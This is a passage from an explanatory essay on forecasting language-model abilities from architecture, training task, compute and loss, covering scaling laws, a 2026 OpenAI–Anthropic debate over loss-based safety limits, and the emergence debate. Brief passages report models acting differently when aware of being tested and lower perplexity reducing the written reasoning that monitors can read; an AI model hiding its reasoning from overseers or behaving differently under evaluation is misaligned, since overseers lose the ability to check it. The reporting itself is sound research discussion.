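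The theory also implies that models should struggle to copy strings with repeated symbols. The models copied such strings almost perfectly up to 50 tokens. But when Veitsman and colleagues gave them meaningless paragraphs of about 500 tokens, mistakes began mainly at tokens that had appeared earlier with a different continuation, as the theory predicts. The architecture was enough to predict where errors would begin, but not how well the models would do at ordinary lengths or which direction they would favour.

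### Predicting from the training task

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, started from the training task instead. They expected training on next-word prediction over internet text to affect models' performance even on tasks where probability should be irrelevant. They predicted that models would do better on common tasks than on equally complex rare ones, better when the correct answer is likely text, and somewhat better when the input is likely text.

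The second prediction follows from Bayes' rule, which says that the probability of an output given an input is proportional to

P(input | output) × P(output)

A coded message has only one correct decoding, so the first factor, how well the message fits a sentence, should determine the answer. But a network's estimate of that fit will be imperfect. If the message appears to fit the correct sentence ten times better than a rival, but the rival is a hundred times more common in English, the network will favor the rival by ten to one.

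GPT-4's accuracy on shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, varied with how likely the answer was and how common the shift was. With a shift of 13, it decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. People use shifts of 1, 3 and 13 much more often than the others, and GPT-4 got at least 50% right on each of those three and less than 3% on every other shift. It scored 82% with a shift of 1, 2% with a shift of 2 and 76% with a shift of 3, so difficulty in the ordinary sense cannot explain the pattern. For one message with a shift of 12, GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" instead of "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning".

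Sorting served as a control. Alphabetical order is about 150 times as common in web text as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 scored 80% on alphabetical sorting and 32% on reverse alphabetical sorting. For numbers, ascending and descending order are about equally common, and GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending and 80% on descending.

These predictions are about which of two cases is harder. The figures of 51% and 13% can't be derived from the reasoning, and McCoy and colleagues did not claim that a language model could never do any of the tasks. They also left out post-training, which turned out to matter a great deal.

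In 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason in steps before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), and the gap between common and rare tasks almost disappeared. On acronyms made from the second letters of words, GPT-4 had scored 3% and o1 scored 99.9%. But o1 used far more reasoning tokens on these than on ordinary acronyms, and the gap came back when the researchers made the sorting and cipher tasks harder. o1 was also still more accurate when the correct answer was more likely text, with cipher accuracy ranging from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely.

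So the prediction that models would be less accurate on unlikely sentences held up better than any prediction that they would fail. The effect may be hard to see in newer models, which can decode a cipher by writing and running a few lines of code. The original reasoning does not cover that case, because the program gives the right answer however unlikely the sentence is.

### Limits and positive predictions

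*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) makes a more exact prediction from data, using two measurements of text. The first is how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, which is roughly as n^(−β). The second is how quickly the uncertainty about the next token that more context could remove shrinks with the context length n, which is roughly as n^(−γ). In a training set of D tokens, random noise hides links weaker than about 1/√D. A model can therefore learn to use context only up to a length proportional to D^(1/(2β)), and the part of its loss that more data could remove falls as D^(−γ/(2β)). Anyone can calculate this exponent without training a model, but it describes the average loss and not any particular ability.

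Limits are easier to derive from an architecture than positive predictions, because a limit has to hold for all weights and so can be proved without considering training. For XOR, a few lines of algebra showed that a single unit is not enough, and one example showed that two are. Predicting that two units will compute XOR after training is harder, because the outcome depends on their starting weights and biases. If these are all negative, both units output 0 for all four inputs. Small changes to their weights then have no effect on the error, so training never changes them and the network never learns XOR.

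## How far do compute and loss predict abilities?

To predict a model's abilities before training it, developers usually fit an empirical curve that forecasts the model's loss from the compute they plan to use, then estimate from the loss how well the model will do on tasks. The first step works well as long as the developer keeps to one training recipe. The second has always been less reliable, and reinforcement learning has made it even less so.

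### From compute to loss

A developer can use additional compute to train a larger network or to train on more text. If N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens, training takes roughly 6ND operations, because each token requires two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to change the weights. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls smoothly as N, D and compute grow, with some of these trends spanning more than seven powers of ten.

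Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised these curves in 2022. They trained more than 400 models, the largest with about 16 billion weights, and fitted a formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that even an unlimited network with unlimited text would have, since nobody can always guess the next word. The second term is the penalty for a finite network, and the third is the penalty for finite text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens of text, this gives:

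Size term: 406.4 / (7·10¹⁰)^0.34 ≈ 0.083

Text term: 410.7 / (1.4·10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 0.163

L ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

That is a perplexity of about 7. The team trained a model of this size, called Chinchilla, using about 5.9·10²³ operations. DeepMind had used nearly as much compute on an earlier model, Gopher, which had four times as many weights but was trained on only about a fifth as much text. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher. Chinchilla also did better on most tasks, scoring 67.5% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, against 60% for Gopher. So even within one company's training methods, loss depends on how the developer divides compute between model size and amount of text, as well as on the total.

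In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI refitted the formula to data recovered from one of the paper's charts. They had noticed that the original margins of error were implausibly narrow. Margins that narrow would have required more than 600,000 training runs, and the original team had probably done fewer than 500.

| For 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens | 2022 constants | 2024 constants |
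|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Size term | 0.083 (A = 406.4, a = 0.34) | 0.081 (A = 482.0, a = 0.348) |
| Text term | 0.163 (B = 410.7, b = 0.28) | 0.075 (B = 2085.4, b = 0.366) |
| Loss | 1.94 | 1.97 |

The two versions give nearly the same loss for Chinchilla, but the first predicts that unlimited text would reduce it by 0.163, while the second predicts a reduction less than half as large.

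The 2022 and 2024 constants also imply different ways to divide compute between model size N and training text D. Raising N by 1% and lowering D by 1% leaves compute almost unchanged. It shrinks the size term by about a% and increases the text term by about b%, so loss is lowest when a times the size term equals b times the text term. For Chinchilla, the 2022 constants put these products at 0.028 and 0.046, which would mean that the model should have been smaller and trained on more text. With the 2024 constants, both are about 0.028, so the split was almost ideal. A fitted formula can therefore predict the total loss well even when its separate terms are wrong, which makes it risky to use far outside the range of the original runs.

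The constants also change when developers find better text, a better architecture or a better training method. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months since 2012. Someone who knows only a new model's training compute therefore can't say much about its loss.

### What OpenAI predicted for GPT-4

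The GPT-4 technical report, which OpenAI published in March 2023, describes a very accurate prediction of the model's final loss on a body of OpenAI's own unpublished code. The company made the prediction shortly after training began, without using any results from the run. It fitted the curve L = aC^b + c, where L is loss and C is compute, to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth as much compute as GPT-4.

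OpenAI also tried to predict an ability, using HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI found that the average of −log(pass rate) fell roughly as a power of compute. It extended this curve from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict GPT-4's results. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. The forecast was very accurate for the third easiest group and nearly as good for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

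The hardest problems were probably excluded because the method uses the logarithm of the pass rate. If a small model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, −log(pass rate) is 9.2, which can be plotted. But when no small model ever solves the problem, the measured pass rate is 0, −log(pass rate) is infinite, and there is no curve to extend. The method therefore works only for abilities that small models already have to a slight degree, which excludes the abilities people most want to be warned about.

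OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict, such as performance on a task called Hindsight Neglect. Each question describes a bet and its outcome, then asks whether taking the bet was the right decision. For example, a man accepts a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $5, and happens to win. Accepting was still the wrong decision, because the bet loses $89.50 on average. Among OpenAI's earlier models, the larger ones did worse on this task because they judged the bet by its outcome. GPT-4 got nearly every question right, whereas extending the earlier trend would have predicted a further decline.

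### From loss to task scores

The best evidence that loss is a good guide to ability comes from models that are nearly identical except in size and length of training. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on the same text, with the same architecture and the same tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens). They tested the models at many points during training on twelve English and Chinese benchmarks. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, even when one was small and trained for a long time and the other was large and trained briefly.

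On some tasks, such as trivia questions, scores rose steadily as loss fell. On others, including MMLU and arithmetic word problems, they stayed at the level of guessing until loss reached about 2.2, and only then began to rise. Du and colleagues proposed calling an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it, which replaces size with loss in the definition that Wei and colleagues had given. (They found the same threshold with finer-grained scoring, which bears on the dispute over whether such jumps are real.)

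A threshold like this would be useful to a developer planning to train a bigger model in the same way, because that model's loss is fairly predictable. But Du and colleagues found the threshold by testing models on both sides of it. The 2.2 figure also applies only to their text and tokenizer. A tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces raises the loss per token without making the model worse, because there is more to predict in each piece.

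Hong Liu and colleagues showed in 2022 that models with the same loss can perform differently when adapted to other tasks. They trained networks on simplified languages, some of them generated by formal grammars, until the loss was close to the lowest possible. Training further, or training a larger network to the same loss, still improved performance on the other tasks. Their explanation is that many settings of the weights give the same loss, and ordinary training drifts towards "flat" ones, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. Networks in flatter regions did better on the other tasks.

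In principle, two networks could both have a perfect loss but differ greatly in how easily they adapt to a new task. A network that stored the correct probabilities for every possible passage in a table might contain nothing useful for the new task, whereas one that had learned the grammar would adapt easily.

These results are compatible. Du and colleagues kept everything fixed except model size and training length, and their models were still far from the lowest possible loss. Liu and colleagues changed what Du and colleagues had kept fixed, or continued training after loss had stopped falling. Loss seems to predict scores well within a family of models, so a forecaster has to estimate how much the next model will differ from that family.

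### OpenAI's proposal

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies compare their models by perplexity, or equivalently by loss, and use it to inform shared safety standards. He argued that the many methods developers use mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of text. As Kaplan (2026) describes the plan in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, companies could adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and agree not to cross each limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring what AI systems do.

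Pachocki supported this with figures that companies normally keep secret. The main ones, listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), are losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, OpenAI's models went from choosing among the equivalent of 2.7 equally likely tokens to 2.1. The losses are much lower than Chinchilla's because OpenAI measures loss on code, which is more predictable than ordinary writing.

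Loss is a useful measure because it sums up a wide range of abilities in one number and can still show improvement after models answer every question on an exam correctly. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, so it may give early warning of abilities nobody has tested for yet. In *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, according to Mowshowitz (2026), Pachocki also acknowledged that loss depends on arbitrary choices of test text and tokenizer, that nobody knows how low it can go, and that it may be too remote from practical abilities.

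*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the change might come from how OpenAI measured loss. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) considers this possible but unlikely, though it notes that OpenAI admits it has only a small amount of test text, and that it changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

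If the bend is real, OpenAI could reach the next range soon. An unreleased model from November already had a loss of 0.732, and at the 2026 rate it would take about two and a half months to get from there to 0.70. That forecast does not cover what a model with a loss of 0.70 could do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, responded to the chart by remarking that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, and he seems to be right. OpenAI could say that new mathematics appeared at about 0.76 only because it had seen what a model with that loss did.

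### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on smooth loss curves and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's losses and praised Pachocki for publishing OpenAI's. He called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. But he argued a limit based on loss would miss a lot of what makes models capable.

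His main evidence is a comparison of loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives the figures from his charts:

| Model | Loss on its developer's own test text | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
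| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

The two companies' model losses are not comparable, because each company uses its own code and units. The scores are only roughly comparable, since Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one. But the argument needs only comparisons among OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, yet o1 scores 15.5 points higher. That gain is more than 1.5 times GPT-4.5's gain over GPT-4o, even though GPT-4.5 has a substantially lower loss than GPT-4o. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped OpenAI from training GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more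 capable.

Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan concludes a model's loss usually sets a lower limit on its abilities but no upper limit. This fits the table. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released without training them to reason at length, show roughly what a model can do at a given loss with little reinforcement learning. Of the two, the model with the lower loss is also more capable.

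Lower loss also goes with higher scores across seven of Anthropic's models from 2026, three of them unreleased. Scores rise from 169.9 at a loss of 0.250 to 186.3 at 0.225. The one exception, an unreleased model from August, had a lower loss than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but scored slightly less (175.8 against 177.4). So Kaplan's comparison shows that the link between loss and ability is loose when developers change how they train a model after pretraining, not that the link has disappeared.

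### Why GPT-4o and o1 differ

OpenAI presumably built o1 on the same pretrained network as GPT-4o or a very similar one, which would explain why the losses match. The companies measure loss before reinforcement learning, so the figure doesn't reflect anything a model gains in that stage. Measuring loss again afterwards wouldn't help, because reinforcement learning doesn't aim to lower it.

A model can get better at answering questions while its loss on online text gets worse. Suppose that a question has two possible answers and that people online give the right one 30% of the time. A model that predicts online text perfectly gives the right answer a probability of 0.3, and its average loss on the answer is 0.61, the lowest possible. If reinforcement learning then raises the model's rate of right answers from 30% to 99%, its loss on the same text rises to 3.2, because it now gives a probability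 of only 0.01 to the wrong answer, which most people wrote.

The other reason is that models can reason at run time. As the example of the five balls showed, a transformer can solve more problems if it writes out intermediate steps, but loss doesn't measure what a model could work out that way. Pachocki makes the related point that reasoning in steps does not reduce a model's perplexity.

OpenAI's announcement of o1 in September 2024 included results on the 2024 AIME, a difficult 15-question mathematics contest for American secondary-school students:

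| Model and method | Average share of problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one answer | 12% |
| o1, one answer | 74% |
| o1, most common of 64 answers | 83% |
| o1, best of 1,000 answers, chosen by a trained scorer | 93% |

The increase from 12% to 74% reflects both reinforcement learning and the longer reasoning it taught o1 to do. The later improvements came from using more compute at run time with the same o1 weights, and the last also added a scorer. All four results correspond to a loss of about 0.904. A forecaster who knew the loss exactly would still need to know what reinforcement learning the model had received, how many attempts it was given and how the answer was chosen from them, because these are part of what it means to say that a model can do something.

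Loss should be a better guide to what models can do without written reasoning, since that is closer to what it measures. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, the pseudonymous draganover (2026) collected results from several sources and found that improving perplexity consistently increases what models can do without writing out their reasoning. This supports part of Pachocki's case. As loss falls, people who supervise AI systems by reading their written reasoning will see less of that reasoning, whatever happens to overall scores.

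### How much of recent progress does loss capture?

The figures from late 2026 also show that someone who tracked only loss would have missed a speed-up in AI capabilities in 2024 and might have expected too large a one in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began to rise nearly twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The loss of OpenAI's models was hardly changing then, and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. When the loss of OpenAI's models began to fall much faster in 2026, METR, the evaluation group for which Cotra and Denain wrote their analysis, found no acceleration of similar size in the index.

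In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure the differences in ability that loss doesn't capture. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, ranging from 8 billion to a trillion weights. For each one, he measured the perplexity of the pretrained model it came from, corrected for differences between tokenizers. He then fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch index from its log-perplexity and release date. The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores.

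At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of that pace (plausible range 35% to 75%) would continue even if perplexity stopped improving. Ivanov infers that, if the same holds for the leading companies' models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

Critics of OpenAI's chart had objected that recent models train more on code, so measuring perplexity on code makes them look better than they are. Ivanov measured it on code, web pages and a miscellaneous mixture, and the result hardly changed. This is reassuring about public-weight models, but it can't rule out a problem with OpenAI's own small test set. The sample is also small, at nineteen models, and release date is a proxy for everything that changed over 18 months, including better reinforcement learning, longer reasoning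 and perhaps more training on material that resembles the benchmarks.

Kaplan's other objections concern what would happen if loss became a limit. A company could make its loss look worse without weakening the finished model, for instance by changing how it reduces the size of the training steps near the end of pretraining, or by training the network to do something else as well as predict the next token. Customers don't pay for low loss, so the company would lose almost nothing by doing this. In an extreme example from Ivanov, a model that never outputs the letter Z gives zero probability to any text that contains one, so its perplexity is infinite, however capable it is in other ways.

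Kaplan also thinks that limiting only pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which may be more dangerous. He cites four Claude models post-trained in the same period, whose scores for misaligned behaviour in automated tests fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. He calls this evidence preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most aware that it was being tested. He would keep loss as an early warning but add an index of finished models' abilities, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. He would also have outside evaluators work inside the companies. Pachocki also wanted to combine loss with other measurements, so the two disagree mainly about how much to rely on loss.

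### Compute as a stand-in in law

Legislators began using training compute as a sign of ability before companies published any of these figures. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", which bring extra safety duties, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A model with 300 billion weights trained on 5.6 trillion tokens would just exceed that threshold. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can extend the duties to a model that used less compute. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations.

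Compute is useful for prediction because developers know roughly how much they will use before training begins. It is also easy to measure and hard to disguise. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that compute is a good first filter for deciding which models deserve closer inspection, provided that regulators then examine the models themselves.

The main criticism is that the relation between compute and ability keeps changing. Sara Hooker argued this in 2024 and called the thresholds then in use shortsighted. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today will take 10²⁴ in a little over two years, well below the European threshold. Compute doesn't reliably rank even one company's models. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, GPT-5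 outperformed GPT-4.5 with less training compute because OpenAI put more effort into post-training. A count of training operations also leaves out the compute used for reasoning at run time.

On the day of Kaplan's reply, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, often far fewer. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier indefinitely without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single training run, although it would still need enormous compute for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. He finds faults in loss as a guide to ability, but considers it far better than total training compute. Anthropic has been asking legislators since June 2026 to lower the threshold for large developers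 to 10²⁵ operations.

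## Are sudden jumps in ability real?

Loss falls smoothly as developers scale up a model, but scores on some tasks stay at the level of guessing through several model sizes and then rise steeply. If the models really change that abruptly, someone forecasting from small models may get no warning. The jumps could instead come from how researchers score the answers, in which case a better scoring method should make them disappear. There are good examples of both kinds of jump.

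### The 2022 claim

Wei and colleagues defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger ones have, and supported the idea with dozens of examples. Their main charts cover five model families: GPT-3, PaLM, Gopher, Chinchilla and LaMDA. In most tests, the prompt contained a few solved examples followed by a new question.

On one test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion weights (about 2·10²² training operations), and then the score rose sharply. LaMDA models showed the same jump at 68 billion weights (about 10²³ operations). For sums with four or five digits, GPT-3 needed 175 billion weights.

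In another test, Word in Context, the model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected that its basic design was the cause. PaLM had a broadly similar design but did better than guessing once it reached 540 billion weights.

Wei and colleagues did not think that an ability always appears at the same model size. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion weights beat guessing while larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models did not, perhaps because PaLM had better training text. They also anticipated the main objection to their claim, that counting only exact answers as correct could hide gradual progress. When they checked six of the tasks, the probability that small models assigned to the right answers rose steadily with model size while their scores stayed flat. But they considered this explanation incomplete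 because scores also jumped on multiple-choice tasks.

### Ten steps in a row

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) developed the objection into a theory and tested it. Suppose a task takes ten steps and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. The model then gets the whole task right with probability p¹⁰.

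| Chance of getting one step right (p) | Average number of wrong steps | Chance of getting all ten right (p¹⁰) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. As p rises, the average number of wrong steps falls steadily, but the chance of a perfect answer stays near zero until p is fairly high, then rises sharply. Small tests exaggerate this jump. At p = 0.5, a test of 100 such problems would show no successes about nine times in ten, and researchers would probably report that the model lacked the ability.

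In theory, a model whose average loss on each token of the answer is ℓ gives the right token a probability of about e^(−ℓ), and gets an L-token answer right with probability of about e^(−Lℓ). The negative logarithm of that success rate is Lℓ, so if ℓ falls as a power of model size, −log(success rate) does too, even though the success rate itself seems to jump. This may be why OpenAI could forecast much of GPT-4's programming score by plotting −log(pass rate).

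Schaeffer and colleagues tested the theory on four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion weights, which had to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When only a perfect answer counted, performance on the longer answers jumped as models got larger. When the researchers rescored the same outputs by the number of tokens someone would have to change, add or delete to correct them, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model did better than chance, and that accuracy fell roughly as pᴸ with answer length.

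They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that had supplied many of the claimed jumps. More than 92% of the jumps on a hand-labelled list appeared under just two scores. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model's most probable option is the right one. For LaMDA, they replaced the second of these with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer, and the jumps disappeared. Some jumps may also have been luck. With about 220 tasks, 40 scores and ten model families, BIG-Bench offers some 88,000 combinations in which to find one. (The paper puts the number at about a million, but that isn't what its figures multiply to.)

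Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps in image networks, where to their knowledge none had been reported. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks got bigger. When they instead scored the same networks by the share of photographs with an error below a cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. They got the same effect with networks that read handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network read several in a row correctly. These experiments show that the choice of score can produce a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly did not claim that every reported jump arose this way, and the experiments can't establish that.

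### Does partial credit matter?

Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, a research institute, that there was no evidence that in bigger models "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". The theory multiplies the parts rather than adding them, but it still predicts the whole from them. The formula p¹⁰ is what Broad would have called a law of composition. Anyone who knows the formula, and knows that p is 0.9, can calculate the 35% without testing any complete answers.

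People often need the complete answer, however. A total with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one bad line may not run. If a task needs ten correct steps, a model with a chance p = 0.7 of getting each step right is nearly useless, while one with p = 0.99 is fairly reliable. The jump in usefulness is therefore real, but under the theory, someone might predict it by measuring p in smaller models.

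That works only if the task breaks down into steps that someone knows how to score. The theory also assumes independent errors, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is false of real models. If the ten steps always succeeded or failed together, the chance of a perfect answer would be p, and the score would rise as smoothly as p does. Above all, the theory assumes that p improves smoothly. If a model can't do a step at all until it learns a particular method, p may jump too. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists did not think the work had fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

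Partial-credit scores can also measure the wrong thing. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of adding 10 and 11. The answers 22 and 11 each have one wrong digit, so counting wrong digits gives them the same score, although 22 is much closer to the correct answer, 21. A model might therefore improve its score steadily by learning what answers usually look like, while making little progress in addition.

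### The wrong options on a multiple-choice test

Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict for a different reason, even though the model makes only one choice per question. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* that these scores depend on the probability a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one.

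Suppose a question has four options and the model gives the right one a probability of 0.4. If it divides the remaining 0.6 equally, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly. So we can't predict the score from the right option's probability alone.

Extra training can even turn a right answer into a wrong one while making the right answer more probable. A language model spreads its probability over all possible text, and most of it may go to text that isn't among the answer options. Suppose a small model gives the right option 2% and the most probable wrong option 1%, and a larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The larger model gives the right answer twice the probability but chooses the wrong one. The researchers found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together, presumably because a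 better model has learned what kind of answer to expect.

Researchers measured how much the choice of score affects predictability, using five families of openly available models and twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between the models' scores and their training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the logarithm of the probability of the right answer among all possible text. When the score was the right answer's probability relative to the other options, only 40% of questions had a correlation above 0.75. Marking answers as right or wrong lowered the correlations further.

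Averaging over many questions does not remove the problem, because a shift in probability between two wrong options matters only when one of them is close to overtaking the right one. The Brier score removed LaMDA's jumps in the 2023 study, but it also depends on the wrong options, so it can change smoothly and still be hard to forecast. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate curve to each wrong option on each question, but they don't know whether these curves would extrapolate well.

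### The same recipe with different seeds

Researchers usually train one model of each size. If luck affects what a model learns, a chart made from single runs can show a jump where the odds of success have changed only gradually.

Luck in training comes from the random seed, a number that determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. They trained 200 models of each size, identical except for the seed. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, one of models that could add the longer numbers and one of models that mostly could not. As the models got bigger, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result changed abruptly from failure to success.

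To see how this affects a chart, imagine five model sizes and suppose that a successful run scores 95% and a failed one 5%.

| Model size | Chance that a run succeeds | Average score over many runs | Score in one possible series of single runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14% | 5% |
| 2 | 30% | 32% | 5% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 95% |
| 4 | 70% | 68% | 95% |
| 5 | 90% | 86% | 95% |

The average rises in a straight line, but the last column looks like a clear case of emergence. With these odds, a series of single runs shows one clean jump about 57% of the time and at least one drop as size increases about 41% of the time.

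The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer by the model's loss on its worst token, which changes smoothly, so strict scoring did not create them. This counts against the view that a graded score will always turn a jump into a smooth curve. Some runs succeeded once the models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer (heads are copies of the attention step that run side by side, each with its own queries and keys), but most did not succeed until the models were larger. This counts against the view that the jump marks the size at which an ability first becomes possible.

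For a more realistic test, Zhao and colleagues made 80 copies of Qwen2.5, an existing language model with half a billion weights, because training a large model from scratch 80 times would be too expensive. They replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random numbers, then trained the copies further on news articles mixed with questions from MMLU, the exam benchmark. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored near zero. At 10% MMLU, some copies scored near zero and the rest scored 25% or more. Above 20% MMLU, all of them scored roughly 25% or more. A model with 1.5 billion weights reached that score every time with the 10% mixture.

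Since guessing among four options gives 25%, much of this jump comes from learning to reply with a valid option. The copies near zero may have learned just as much about history or law as the others. The clusters remained when the researchers measured loss on the MMLU answers, but the distribution of the copies' overall training loss had a single smooth peak and didn't show the split.

A larger model can also be less predictable than a smaller one. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained transformers to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler wrong one. On sentences that distinguish the two rules, nearly all the three-layer models scored around 70%, because they applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they consistently applied the wrong rule. The 100 copies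 of BERT that varied so much on the sentences about the doctor and the lawyer differed in a similar way.

### Smooth curves made of sudden steps

A model's loss can fall smoothly even if it learns individual things suddenly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that much of what a model learns comes in "quanta", indivisible pieces such as a fact or a small procedure, which the model either has or lacks. It learns the most frequently useful quanta first, and bigger models and longer training add rarer ones.

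Suppose the pieces are ranked from most to least useful, and piece k helps with a share of the text proportional to 1/k^(α+1), where α is positive. After a model has learned the first n pieces, its avoidable loss (the loss above the minimum possible) is then roughly proportional to 1/n^α. With α = 0.4, going from 10 pieces to 100 cuts the avoidable loss by about 60%, and so does going from 100 to 1,000. Going from 100 pieces to 101 cuts it by only about 0.4%, even though the model goes from completely lacking piece 101 to having it.

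The theory also predicts the order in which a model learns the pieces and roughly how much text each one needs. If every piece takes the same number of relevant examples to learn, a piece that is useful a tenth as often needs ten times as much text. With α = 0.4, piece 100 needs about 25 times as much text as piece 10.

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task out of 500 puzzles to show that this could happen. In each puzzle, a network had to determine whether a particular set of three digits in a string of 100 contained an odd number of ones. Some puzzles came up far more often than others. Small networks learned individual puzzles suddenly, roughly from most to least frequent, while their average loss fell smoothly.

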